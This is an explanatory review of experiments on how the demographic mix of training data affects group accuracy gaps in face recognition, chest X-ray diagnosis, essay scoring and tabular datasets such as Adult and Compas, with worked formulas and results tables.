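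Scoring accuracy can also vary between groups when the human grades are uncertain. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French exams, found no overall bias by gender or the writer's usual language. But among essays on which the human graders agreed only weakly, usual language explained up to 20% of the variation in one model's accuracy.

Graders of science tests are supposed to judge understanding separately from language, but earlier research found that science teachers don't always do this. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports the same problem with AI scoring in physics. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang in which an automated writing scorer added no bias of its own against English learners but reproduced the bias in the human grades.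 Independent graders who judged the content without penalising the English might reveal that bias.

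## Face recognition and chest X-ray models trained on balanced data

Public collections of faces and chest X-rays are large enough for researchers to choose the training mix. They can train the same network on men only, on women only and on several mixtures, then test each version on both sexes. Face recognition models trained on equal numbers of men and women usually made more errors on women. Chest X-ray models trained on equal numbers were sometimes less accurate for one sex, and which sex depended on the dataset.

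Uneven accuracy on faces is usually attributed to unrepresentative training data, largely because of *Gender Shades* (2018). In that study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses people's gender from photographs, and found that it was wrong most often about darker-skinned women. Training data seemed the obvious cause because the most popular face datasets consisted mainly of white people. But Buolamwini and Gebru could not retrain the commercial products on different data to see whether the errors went away.

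### Changing the share of women

Face recognition software, unlike software that guesses gender, has to decide whether two photographs show the same person. A network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and the software declares a match if the similarity between the two lists passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, where the software treats two people as one, but increases misses, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

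Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 networks on web photographs, one for each combination of two datasets, seven mixes of men and women, and three loss functions. The next table shows results for the most accurate combination of dataset and loss function. Each training set contained about 22,500 people and about 1.9 million images. The figures are the percentages of same-person pairs the network failed to match when it was set to wrongly match only one different-person pair in 100,000.

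| Women in the training data | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 5.06 | 0.19 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 3.49 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 2.55 | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| 75% | 1.41 | 2.43 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 9.09 | 2.29 | 5.21 | 1.65 |

When trained on equal numbers of men and women, the network missed white women 3.4 times as often as white men, and Black women 5.6 times as often as Black men. The ratio of men to women mattered most when one sex was absent from the training data. Replacing a quarter of the women in an all-female training set with men cut the miss rate for white men from 9.09% to 1.41%.

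The gap was smallest with 75% women, both here and on the two other test collections. Compared with equal numbers of men and women, this mix nearly doubled the misses for white men and barely helped white women. The paper's abstract wrongly states that a mostly male training set minimises the gap. A later review, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), reports the result correctly.

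The pattern was similar with the other datasets and loss functions. In 24 comparisons after training on the largest balanced sets, results were better for men in 22 and for women in one. The other was a tie because the network failed almost completely on both sexes. Albiero and colleagues trained each combination only once, so small differences, such as 0.76% against 0.79%, may be due to chance.

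### More men and better results for women

In the table above, training sets with a larger share of women also contain more women. Three of the training sets contain the same 22,499 women but different numbers of men, so the share of women varies while their number stays fixed.

| Men added to the 22,499 women | Women's share | White women missed | Black women missed | White men missed | Black men missed |
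|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.29% | 1.65% | 9.09% | 5.21% |
| 22,499 | 50% | 0.91% | 0.41% | 0.35% | 0.12% |
| 59,563 | 27% | 0.61% | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Women's results improved as their share of the training data fell. The network seems to have learned things from men's faces that also helped it tell women apart. Removing 37,000 men to balance this dataset would have made the software worse for every group in the table.

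The comparison is imperfect because Albiero and colleagues trained the all-female network for half as many steps as the other two, and the largest set also included 3,680 people whose gender their software could not classify. Whether the extra men helped also depended on the loss function. With softmax loss, which is older and generally less accurate than the loss used in the table, removing the surplus men improved results for both sexes in every test.

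The same experiments make it unlikely that women needed a separate network. Albiero and colleagues compared one network trained on both sexes with two networks, one trained only on men and the other only on women. With the most accurate loss function, the network trained on both sexes did slightly better.

### Hair, make-up and similar faces

Researchers had suggested that long hair and make-up might make women harder to recognise. Albiero and colleagues tested this in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020). Even when they controlled for make-up, hair over the forehead, head position and facial expression, the software distinguished between men more clearly than between women. Training networks on equal numbers of men and women narrowed the difference on one test dataset, but women's same-person and different-person scores still lay closer together than men's.

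A standard measure of this separation is

d′ = (average same-person score − average different-person score) / √[(s₁² + s₂²)/2]

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two kinds of score. In an invented example, men's same-person pairs average 0.70 and their different-person pairs 0.10. Women's averages are 0.65 and 0.15. If every standard deviation is 0.10 and the scores follow a normal distribution, d′ is 6 for men and 5 for women.

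| Threshold | Men missed | Women missed | Men falsely matched | Women falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each sex | 4% | 23% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Set for men, used for everyone | 4% | 11% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

A modest difference in separation therefore produces a large difference in errors. The extra errors can be misses, false matches or both, depending on how the operator sets the threshold.

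Closer scores could mean that women's faces differ less from one another in photographs, or that the network has learned to rely on the wrong details. Training on equal numbers of men and women can correct only the second problem, and only if the network had too few examples of women. The controls in the earlier study also can't rule out every difference between the photographs, such as lighting or changes in hairstyle.

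### Changing the racial mix

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues trained networks on 89 different racial mixes. Every training set had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each, drawn from a dataset that labels people as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. They tested the networks on 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group. The table shows the percentage of pairs that one type of network judged wrongly, counting both missed matches and false matches.

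| Training mix | African | Asian | Indian | Caucasian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 28.3 | 28.3 | 24.8 | 19.3 | 25.2 |
| 60% African, others equal | 24.0 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 19.3 | 23.9 |
| All African | 21.1 | 29.0 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| All Asian | 44.3 | 34.0 | 37.4 | 37.0 | 38.2 |
| Half African, half Caucasian | 23.6 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 16.3 | 22.5 |
| 75% Asian, 25% African | 28.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 28.0 | 29.0 |

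These error rates are far higher than those of commercial software, partly because the training sets were small, but comparing the rows is still informative. The network trained on equal numbers of people from each group made more errors on every group than the one trained only on African and Caucasian faces. It did slightly worse on Asian faces, although its training set included 1,250 Asian people and the other network's included none.

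The photographs of Asian people were apparently less useful for training. Gwilliam and colleagues found that faces filled more of the frame in many of the Asian and Indian training images than in the test images. Counting people by race doesn't reveal this difference. The researchers doubt that it fully explains the unequal results. If it did, training on an even split of African and Caucasian faces would have produced the most equal results, and it didn't.

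Their measure of fairness was the variance of accuracy across the four groups. By that measure, the best mix was 75% Asian and 25% African, in the bottom row. It made accuracy nearly equal by raising the error rate for Caucasian faces from 19.3% to 28.0%, and the other three groups also did worse than with equal numbers. An employer or regulator who looked only at the gap would choose a system that was less accurate for all four groups.

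Gwilliam and colleagues also highlight a much smaller change, from 25% to 30% African faces, which cut the variance from 13.5 to 8.2 without changing average accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because the variance was 12.2 with 28% African faces, and such uneven results from similar mixes suggest that chance played a part. The evidence that much larger African shares help African faces is stronger, since errors on them fell from 28.3% to 24.0% and then to 21.1%.

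Another experiment started with 2,500 people from each group and 10 photographs of each person. The researchers then added 12,500 photographs to one group, either as five more of each existing person or as 10 each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of existing people improved accuracy more than adding new people in all but one comparison. A face recognition dataset can therefore include enough people from a group but too few photographs of each person.

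### Current US government tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photographs, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or sits at the wrong height for a very tall person. False match rates can differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similarity between faces, but also lists under-representation in the training data as a possible cause.

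These explanations overlap, because which facial differences a network learns to detect depends on the people in its training data. Grother (2026) points out in *Face Recognition*, a June NIST presentation, that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, as one would expect if their developers trained them on many Chinese people. However, NIST tests the algorithms as black boxes, so its results can't show how much of the difference comes from training data.

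Most of the submitted algorithms still have false match rates that vary by group. Grother gives figures for one 2023 algorithm, tested on pairs of people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The rate for the Nigerian women was about 220 times that for the Polish men. The difference matters most when software compares one face with many. If f is the false match rate and a watchlist has N people, the chance of at least one false match is

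1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If a watchlist has 500 people, all from the same group as the person the software is checking, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% for a young Polish man and over 99% for an older Nigerian woman. Real watchlists mix groups, which lowers both figures.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches of a database of about 350,000 people. Its examples include false alarm rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for East European women. But a larger group offers more chances for a false match, and the database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women.

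If false matches come almost entirely from a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, adjusting for group size changes the 200 to about 60 and the 19 to about 50. The make-up of the database can therefore hide a problem with a small group, even after training. NIST also gives an example in which no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so very large gaps are not inevitable.

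### X-ray models trained on one sex

A chest X-ray model estimates how likely an image is to show a particular disease. Researchers usually measure the model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it. Suppose two images with the disease score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The image with the disease scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

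In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 diseases. Their main dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had 112,120 images, 43.5% of them from women. They varied the share of women in the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, kept its size at 48,568 images, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. Men's and women's images included the same number of cases of each disease.

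| Change in a sex's share of the training data | Effect on its AUC |
|---|---|
| From 100% to 0% | Consistent decrease |
| From 50% to 25% | Significant decrease on average across the diseases |
| From 50% to 100% | No significant change |

Models trained without images from the sex they were tested on also performed worse with two other types of network and with CheXpert, a second large public dataset. Larrazabal and colleagues plot the AUC values for each disease and mark which differences are significant. As in the interview studies, the repeated splits reuse the same people, so the results look more certain than they are.

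The bottom row suggests that images of men and women are largely interchangeable once a model has enough of both. A balanced training set had about 24,000 images of women, and replacing the men's images with another 24,000 of women brought no clear benefit. At a 25% share, women supplied about 12,000 images, and the shortage made the model less accurate for them. The original NIH data is much closer to balanced than to 25%, so its modest shortage of women probably reduced their accuracy only slightly.

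### A gap that changed direction

Training on equal numbers from each group can leave a gap in accuracy between them, even where the mix of groups affects accuracy. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained networks on NIH and CheXpert chest X-rays with 0%, 50% or 100% women. If imbalance were the only cause of the gap, the sex with more images should have had the higher AUC, but this didn't happen for most of the six diseases they compared.

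The clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. On the NIH data, the networks were more accurate for men at every mix of men and women in the training data, even when they were trained only on women, but on CheXpert they were more accurate for women. An anatomical difference should favour the same sex in both datasets, unless something about the datasets outweighs it.

Weng and colleagues then trained networks to detect pneumothorax on equal numbers of men and women from one dataset and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only when they tested on NIH images, whichever dataset they had trained on. Something about the NIH images or labels therefore made the networks look less accurate for women, and a different training mix would not have removed the gap.

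### Breast tissue

An anatomical explanation is plausible because breast tissue absorbs X-rays and can leave the lungs underexposed. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, breast shadows can also hide signs of disease from radiologists, particularly at the base of the lungs.

To test this, Weng and colleagues cut off the bottom two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. This is good evidence that breast shadows are not the main cause, but it is less conclusive about smaller effects, because the crop also removed part of the lungs, including the areas where shadows cause radiologists the most trouble.

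### Wrong labels and repeated patients

Software extracted the disease labels in both datasets from radiologists' reports. It handles some phrases badly. For example, it may record "no change from previous" as "no finding" even if the earlier image showed a disease.

Such errors can create an accuracy gap during testing. If a share a of the images labelled healthy really show the disease, and the errors are otherwise random, then

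measured AUC = (1 − a) × true AUC + a × 0.5

because the model can only guess when both images in a pair show the disease. Suppose the true AUC is 0.90 for both sexes, but 5% of men's "healthy" images and 15% of women's are mislabelled. The measured AUC is then 0.88 for men and 0.84 for women. Adding more women to the training data wouldn't close this gap.

Some patients also appear far more often than others, with up to 184 images of one person in the NIH data and 89 in CheXpert. A few very ill people can therefore dominate both training and testing. Weng and colleagues used one image per patient, choosing one labelled with the disease where possible. This produced much higher accuracy than picking an image at random, especially on NIH data. They take this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong.

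Part of the improvement may also come from an easier test. When the researchers chose a diseased image for each person who had one, the healthy group contained only people who had never received the disease label. Random selection could have put someone whose lung had recently recovered in that group, and such cases are harder to classify. Weng and colleagues don't report label errors separately for men and women, so we can't tell from their results whether such errors caused the gap.

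### Chest drains

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks used drains as a shortcut. In both NIH and CheXpert data, they were more likely to classify patients without a drain as healthy. They did worst on patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain, and on those who had a drain but no collapsed lung.

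A network that detects collapsed lungs more often when a chest drain is visible could produce a gap between men and women without any difference in anatomy. In an invented example, a network detects 90% of collapsed lungs when a drain is visible and 50% when it isn't. If 70% of men's positive images and 40% of women's show a drain, the network detects 78% of men's cases and 66% of women's. In another hospital where women's images showed drains more often, the network would detect a larger share of women's cases.

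Relying on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs also makes the model less useful to doctors, since a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed. If more images of women were added with the same proportion of drains, the model would learn the same shortcut. The training data needs more images of untreated collapsed lungs, from both sexes, and of patients who still have a drain after recovering.

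### When changing the mix helps

Face recognition and chest X-ray networks both did worse when one sex was missing from their training data, and both improved quickly once the data included some examples of that sex. This fits the explanation by Alloula and colleagues that a group's share of the data matters to the extent that a network represents its members differently from those of other groups. Further balancing brought smaller gains, although Weng and colleagues cite work in which simple balancing was one of the best ways to reduce gaps between groups in X-ray diagnosis.

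The remaining gaps probably have different causes. Face recognition models were more accurate for men in nearly every combination of training data, loss function and test collection, which suggests a general difference between men's and women's faces or in how they appear in photographs. X-ray models were sometimes more accurate for men and sometimes for women, even for the same disease, so the way each dataset was assembled is a more likely cause.

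Developers of interview-scoring models could use the same exchange of datasets to investigate a gap in accuracy between men and women. They would train one model on employer A's interviews and another on employer B's, with the same questions and equal numbers of men and women, and then test both models on both sets. If both models scored women less accurately than men on employer A's interviews but not on employer B's, the developers should examine employer A's recordings and ratings before recruiting more women for the training data.

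## Experiments across several datasets: adding, removing and mislabelling a group

Two papers that each tested several standard datasets disagree about how much a group's share of the training data matters. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) varied the mix of groups and found it the most consistent influence on model performance. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all members of disadvantaged groups from the training data and found that fairness barely changed in most cases. They argue that researchers overemphasise under-representation and should worry more about wrong labels. Both teams used Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census records, and their results on the effect of changing women's share of the data mostly agree.

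### An error curve for each group

Rolf and colleagues model a group's average error as the sum of three terms:

error ≈ σ²m^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ

Here m is the number of group members in the training data and n is the number of people from all groups. The researchers fit the other five numbers separately for each group. The first term shrinks as the group grows, so a large σ² means the group depends heavily on its own examples. The second term shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whichever group the new people belong to. The last term, δ, is a floor that remains however much data is added.

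If developers train a separate model for each group, the second term disappears, because other groups' data can't help. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model can ignore it, the first term disappears. An intermediate case is a linear model in which two groups share the same weights on d inputs but have different average ratings. The error is then approximately the noise variance multiplied by

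1 + 1/m + d/n

The minority's own data are needed only to estimate its average, while everyone's data help estimate the weights. With 20 inputs, 1,000 applicants and 50 minority members, the excess error for the minority is about 0.04 times the noise variance. Fitting a separate formula to the same 50 people would make the excess error ten times as large.

### Fitted results on five datasets

To fit the curve for each dataset, the team trained models on about 120 combinations of sample size and group mix, ten times each. The next table shows the error that the fitted values predict for each group when it makes up half of the training data and when it makes up a tenth, with the total held constant. The error is 1 minus the AUC for skin images and online courses, and the average distance from the true rating, in stars, for book reviews.

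| Task and training size | Group | Error at 50% share | Error at 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: air or land (10,000) | Animals | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| | Vehicles | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Skin images: malignant or benign (4,092) | Aged 55 or over | 0.133 | 0.183 |
| | Under 55 | 0.147 | 0.169 |
| Book reviews: star rating (50,000) | History | 0.531 | 0.541 |
| | Fantasy | 0.552 | 0.568 |
| Online courses: certificate earned (3,897) | Secondary education or less | 0.032 | 0.039 |
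| | More education | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Adult: income over $50,000 (10,771) | Women | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| | Men | 17.5% | 18.0% |

These predictions treat the published coefficients as already squared, because squaring them again would put women's error rate on Adult below 1%.

A group's share matters most for the photographs, where the model classifies whether the subject travels by air or land. A network apparently learns little about planes and cars from pictures of birds and horses, so cutting either group to a tenth roughly doubles the errors on that group. On Adult, the same cut adds only 0.2 percentage points to women's error rate and 0.5 to men's.

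The curve is more reliable for overall trends than for the individual values of σ, p and δ, because quite different values can fit the same results. Alloula and colleagues tried the same formula on chest X-rays in 2025. For one sex, their estimate of σ was 278, with a standard deviation of 647. Results for some groups didn't improve as their share of the data rose, so the curve had no trend to fit, and the researchers used straight lines instead.

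More data from other groups does not always help, although the second term implies that it does. One source in the skin image collection contained only benign cases. When Rolf and colleagues left its 7,401 images out of training, the AUC on images from the other sources rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

### When a proportional or balanced mix is best

If p is the same for every group, the formula gives the mix that minimises average error over the population. Each group's share of the sample should be proportional to

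(population share × σ²)^(1/(p + 1))

The other two terms don't affect the answer, because changing the mix leaves them as they were.

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of applicants, the sample has 1,000 people, p is 1, and σ² is 20 for the majority. The last three columns below give the part of the average error that depends on the mix.

| Minority's σ² compared with the majority's | Best minority share | Error at 10% share | Error at 25% share | Error at 50% share |
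|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 10% | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| Equal | 25% | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Nine times | 50% | 0.200 | 0.096 | 0.072 |

A proportional sample is best here only if the minority depends far less on its own examples than the majority does. When both groups depend equally on their own examples, proportional and balanced samples are equally good, and a sample that is 25% minority is better than either. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that when σ² is the same for all groups, the best sample always gives a smaller-than-average group at least its population share. So even an employer who cares only about average accuracy may have a reason to oversample a minority.

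The sample mix that gives the best average accuracy may not give both groups equal accuracy. In the bottom row, a balanced sample leaves an error of 0.36 for the minority and 0.04 for the majority. Equal errors would require a sample that is 90% minority, and if the groups have different error floors, they might be impossible with any mix.

Employers don't know σ² or p in advance, so Rolf and colleagues tested whether a pilot sample was enough to estimate them. They drew 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews, fitted the curves, and calculated the mix that should give the lowest error for the worse-off genre. On average, this mix gave that genre a lower error than proportional or equal samples did, without raising the overall error.

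But the recommendations varied widely between pilots. The recommended share of history reviews ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new sample of 5,000, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. In hindsight, the best shares were between 1% and 7%, below history's 38% share of all reviews in the population, because fantasy had the higher error. A pilot may indicate which group needs more data, but it is a poor guide to how much more when the final sample will be several times larger.

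### Removing the disadvantaged group

Ceccon and colleagues removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They used seven datasets but eight groupings, because they split the Adult dataset both by gender and by marital status. They left the test data unchanged, so it still contained the disadvantaged group. They repeated each experiment ten times.

The main measure is the true positive rate, the share of people with the positive outcome whom the model identifies. In hiring, it would be the share of suitable applicants whom the model recommends. The table shows the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The first six rows are for logistic regression and the last two for neural networks.

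| Dataset and grouping | Gap, none removed | 20% removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Compas (no reoffending), race | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Crime (low violent crime), race | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
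| German (good credit risk), age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| NIH (chest disease), gender | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin condition), skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Removing even 80% of the group changed no gap by more than 0.03. Removing the whole group significantly widened two gaps, for women on Adult and in the NIH chest X-rays, and significantly narrowed the one for marital status. The X-ray result fits the earlier experiments in which networks did worse on a sex missing from their training data.

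Dataset size helps explain why removing 80% of a group appears to do little harm in the 80% column. Adult has nearly 49,000 records, so removing 80% of the women from the training set still leaves about 2,500, which is plenty for logistic regression with around a hundred inputs. By contrast, removing 80% of the 50 minority applicants in a sample of 1,000 would leave ten.

Removing a group completely is different because the model may have to score inputs that never appeared in its training data. When the researchers removed all the women from the Adult training data, the share of high-earning women that the model identified fell from 53% to 41%. One possible reason is that the census records married men as husbands and married women as wives. A model trained on men can learn that husbands often have high incomes, but it has almost no examples of wives.

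Rolf and colleagues left the husband and wife inputs out of their main analysis of Adult. They compared models with and without inputs that revealed the group, and accuracy at extreme mixes generally fell less in the models without those inputs.

Removing a group from the training data affected more flexible models more strongly. A random forest identified 54% of high-earning women when trained on everyone and 34% when trained only on men. Among unmarried people, it identified 35% of high earners when trained on everyone and 51% when trained only on married people. A simple model with one formula for everybody may therefore not show how much a group's absence would affect a more flexible model, and the effect may be good or bad for the group.

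### Gaps that come from base rates

Scarcity probably doesn't explain most of the gaps in the first column, since removing much more of the group hardly changed them. A more likely cause is a difference in base rates, the share of each group that has the positive outcome. In the Adult dataset, 44.5% of married people earned more than $50,000, compared with 6.7% of unmarried people.

Suppose a single number summarises each person's inputs and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In both groups, people with the positive outcome average d higher than people without it. A model that can tell the groups apart, and predicts the positive outcome whenever its probability exceeds 50%, has a true positive rate of

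Φ(d/2 − ln[(1 − π)/π]/d)

where π is the group's base rate and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With a separation of d = 1.5, the rates are about 0.73 for married people and 0.16 for unmarried people. This gap of 0.57 arises with correct labels, unlimited data and equal separation in both groups. Unmarried people need much stronger evidence to reach a probability of 50%, because so few of them have high incomes.

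The two groups compare differently on other measures of the same model's accuracy. The AUC is 0.86 in both groups, so the model ranks people equally well within each. It misclassifies about 22% of married people but only 6% of unmarried people, even though unmarried people have the lower true positive rate.

The next table repeats the calculation for all eight groupings with the same separation.

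| Dataset and grouping | Base rate, advantaged | Base rate, disadvantaged | Gap from base rates alone | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, marital status | 44.5% | 6.7% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Crime, race | 73.4% | 18.1% | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Adult, gender | 31.3% | 11.4% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 28.3% | 19.0% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Compas, race | 60.9% | 47.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| German, age | 72.8% | 57.9% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
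| Folktables, race | 56.9% | 50.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| NIH, gender | 41.1% | 39.8% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The calculated gaps put the datasets in nearly the same order as the actual gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although the calculation doesn't use the number of people from each group in the training data. The sizes of the calculated gaps are less reliable, because real models don't always have information about a person's group and separation isn't always equal across groups. For instance, high-earning women in the Adult dataset seem easier to identify than the calculation assumes.

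Base rates may also explain why removing unmarried people from the training data helped the high earners among them. A model trained only on married people doesn't learn that high incomes are rare among the unmarried, so being unmarried doesn't lower a person's predicted chance of a high income.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) describe the same effect in diabetes screening in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*. They estimated risk from survey data on 18,000 people and recommended screening for anyone whose risk exceeded 1.5%. When the model took race and ethnicity into account, this rule missed 1.7% of White patients who had diabetes but less than 0.1% of Asian patients who did. The risk estimates were accurate for both groups, but more White patients had a low risk.

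Using a threshold of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would equalise the two rates at 0.7%, but would deny screening to many Asian patients likely to benefit from it. A gap in true positive rates is therefore weak evidence that a group needs more training data, or even that the model is less accurate for that group.

### Flipping labels

In a second set of experiments, Ceccon and colleagues kept everyone in the training data but changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. In hiring, this would be like raters marking 20% of a group's suitable applicants as unsuitable. The first column below gives the AUC of a model that predicts group membership from the other inputs. A higher AUC means those inputs are stronger proxies for group membership.

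| Dataset and grouping | Strength of proxies | Gap, correct labels | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
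| German, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Compas, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Flipping 20% of women's positive labels in the Adult dataset raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as removing every woman from the training data did. The damage was generally greatest where proxies were strong.

Flipped labels work like the raters' half-point deduction in the earlier example, which a model applied to one group only when its inputs revealed who belonged to that group. Let p be a person's true chance of the positive outcome and f the share of the group's positive labels flipped to negative. If the inputs include strong proxies for group membership, the model learns a chance of (1 − f)p for the group's members. With f = 0.2, a member needs a true chance of 62.5% to reach the 50% threshold. Once f reaches 0.5, no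 member can exceed that threshold.

Without proxies for group membership, the model learns (1 − wf)p for everyone, where w is the group's share of the data. With w = 0.1 and f = 0.2, everyone needs a true chance of 51%, so the wrong labels create no gap between groups.

Compas comes close to this second case, and its nearly constant gap is misleading. When all the labels were flipped, the model's true positive rate fell from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants and from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants. The gap narrowed slightly because the model had become nearly useless for both groups. Another model, a support vector classifier, identified nobody in either group, so its gap was zero.

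Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that with 20% of the labels flipped, it may be better to leave the group out. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight groupings, but in most of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. The clearest case was marital status on Adult, where removing the group also narrowed the gap when the labels were correct.

The experiments support the claim that label bias can be very damaging, but they don't show that it is a bigger problem than underrepresentation in practice. Flipping 20% of a group's positive labels and removing 20% of its members are not equally severe errors, and the study doesn't measure how common either is. The labels treated as correct are those in the original data, so if policing has distorted the Compas records, the test data contains the same distortion.

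### Removing proxies

If wrong labels affect a model's predictions through proxies, removing those proxies should reduce the effect. Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly dropped the input most closely related to gender from the Adult dataset, and found that flipped labels then widened the gap less. Removing inputs made less difference on Folktables, where the proxies were already weak.

When groups really differ in base rates, removing proxies can make errors less equal. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained models whose internal representations contained as little information about group membership as possible. Such models select people from each group at about the same rate. If the selection rates are equal, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For marital status in the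 Adult dataset, the sum would be at least 38 percentage points.

In tests on the Adult dataset, an ordinary model had a gap of 0.28 between groups on equalised odds, which compares true and false positive rates. Hiding group membership from the model raised the gap to 0.40 and lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79. Hiding it only among people with the same label reduced the gap to 0.08 and gave an AUC of 0.86. This last method relies on the labels, so it could preserve any bias in them.

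Whether to remove proxies therefore depends on why the base rates differ. Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure of label bias that compares groups by how well a model separates their positive cases from their negative ones. On nearly every dataset, the measure rose as they flipped more labels. But they acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data in which the groups really differ.

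### Small test groups

Some of the null results come from test sets too small to show much. The German credit data has 1,000 records, so a test set of one tenth contains about 19 young applicants, about 11 of them good credit risks. If the model identifies 82% of those 11, the standard error of that rate is about 12 percentage points. The measured gap had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across repetitions, as this calculation would predict.

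With ten repetitions and that much variation, removing all young applicants from the German data would have had to change the gap by about 0.10 for the change to be statistically significant. The same is roughly true of the Crime data. So although the gap on the German data stayed at 0.06 or 0.07, the real change could be several times larger than the observed difference.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) recommends intervals based on resampling for small groups, noting that the variance of a group's average is the variance among its members divided by their number. Halving the standard error of that average therefore takes four times as many people.

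Unlabelled cases can help when ratings are expensive. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines a few labelled hospital records with the scores that several models give to unlabelled ones. Estimates of the models' performance within groups were 5.3 times as accurate by sex, 2.6 times by race and 2.4 times by age as estimates from the labelled data alone. An employer could try the same method with unrated interviews.

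### Why the two studies can both be right

Rolf and colleagues looked mainly at each group's error, while Ceccon and colleagues looked mainly at the difference in true positive rates, which can depend mostly on unequal base rates. Rolf's team also kept the total size of the training set constant when they varied the mix of groups, whereas removing a group makes the training set smaller.

On the Adult dataset, however, the fitted curve predicts almost no effect from reducing women's share, and Ceccon and colleagues found almost none until they removed the last of the women. The curve doesn't cover that step, because Rolf and colleagues fitted it only to samples with at least 50 members of the group.

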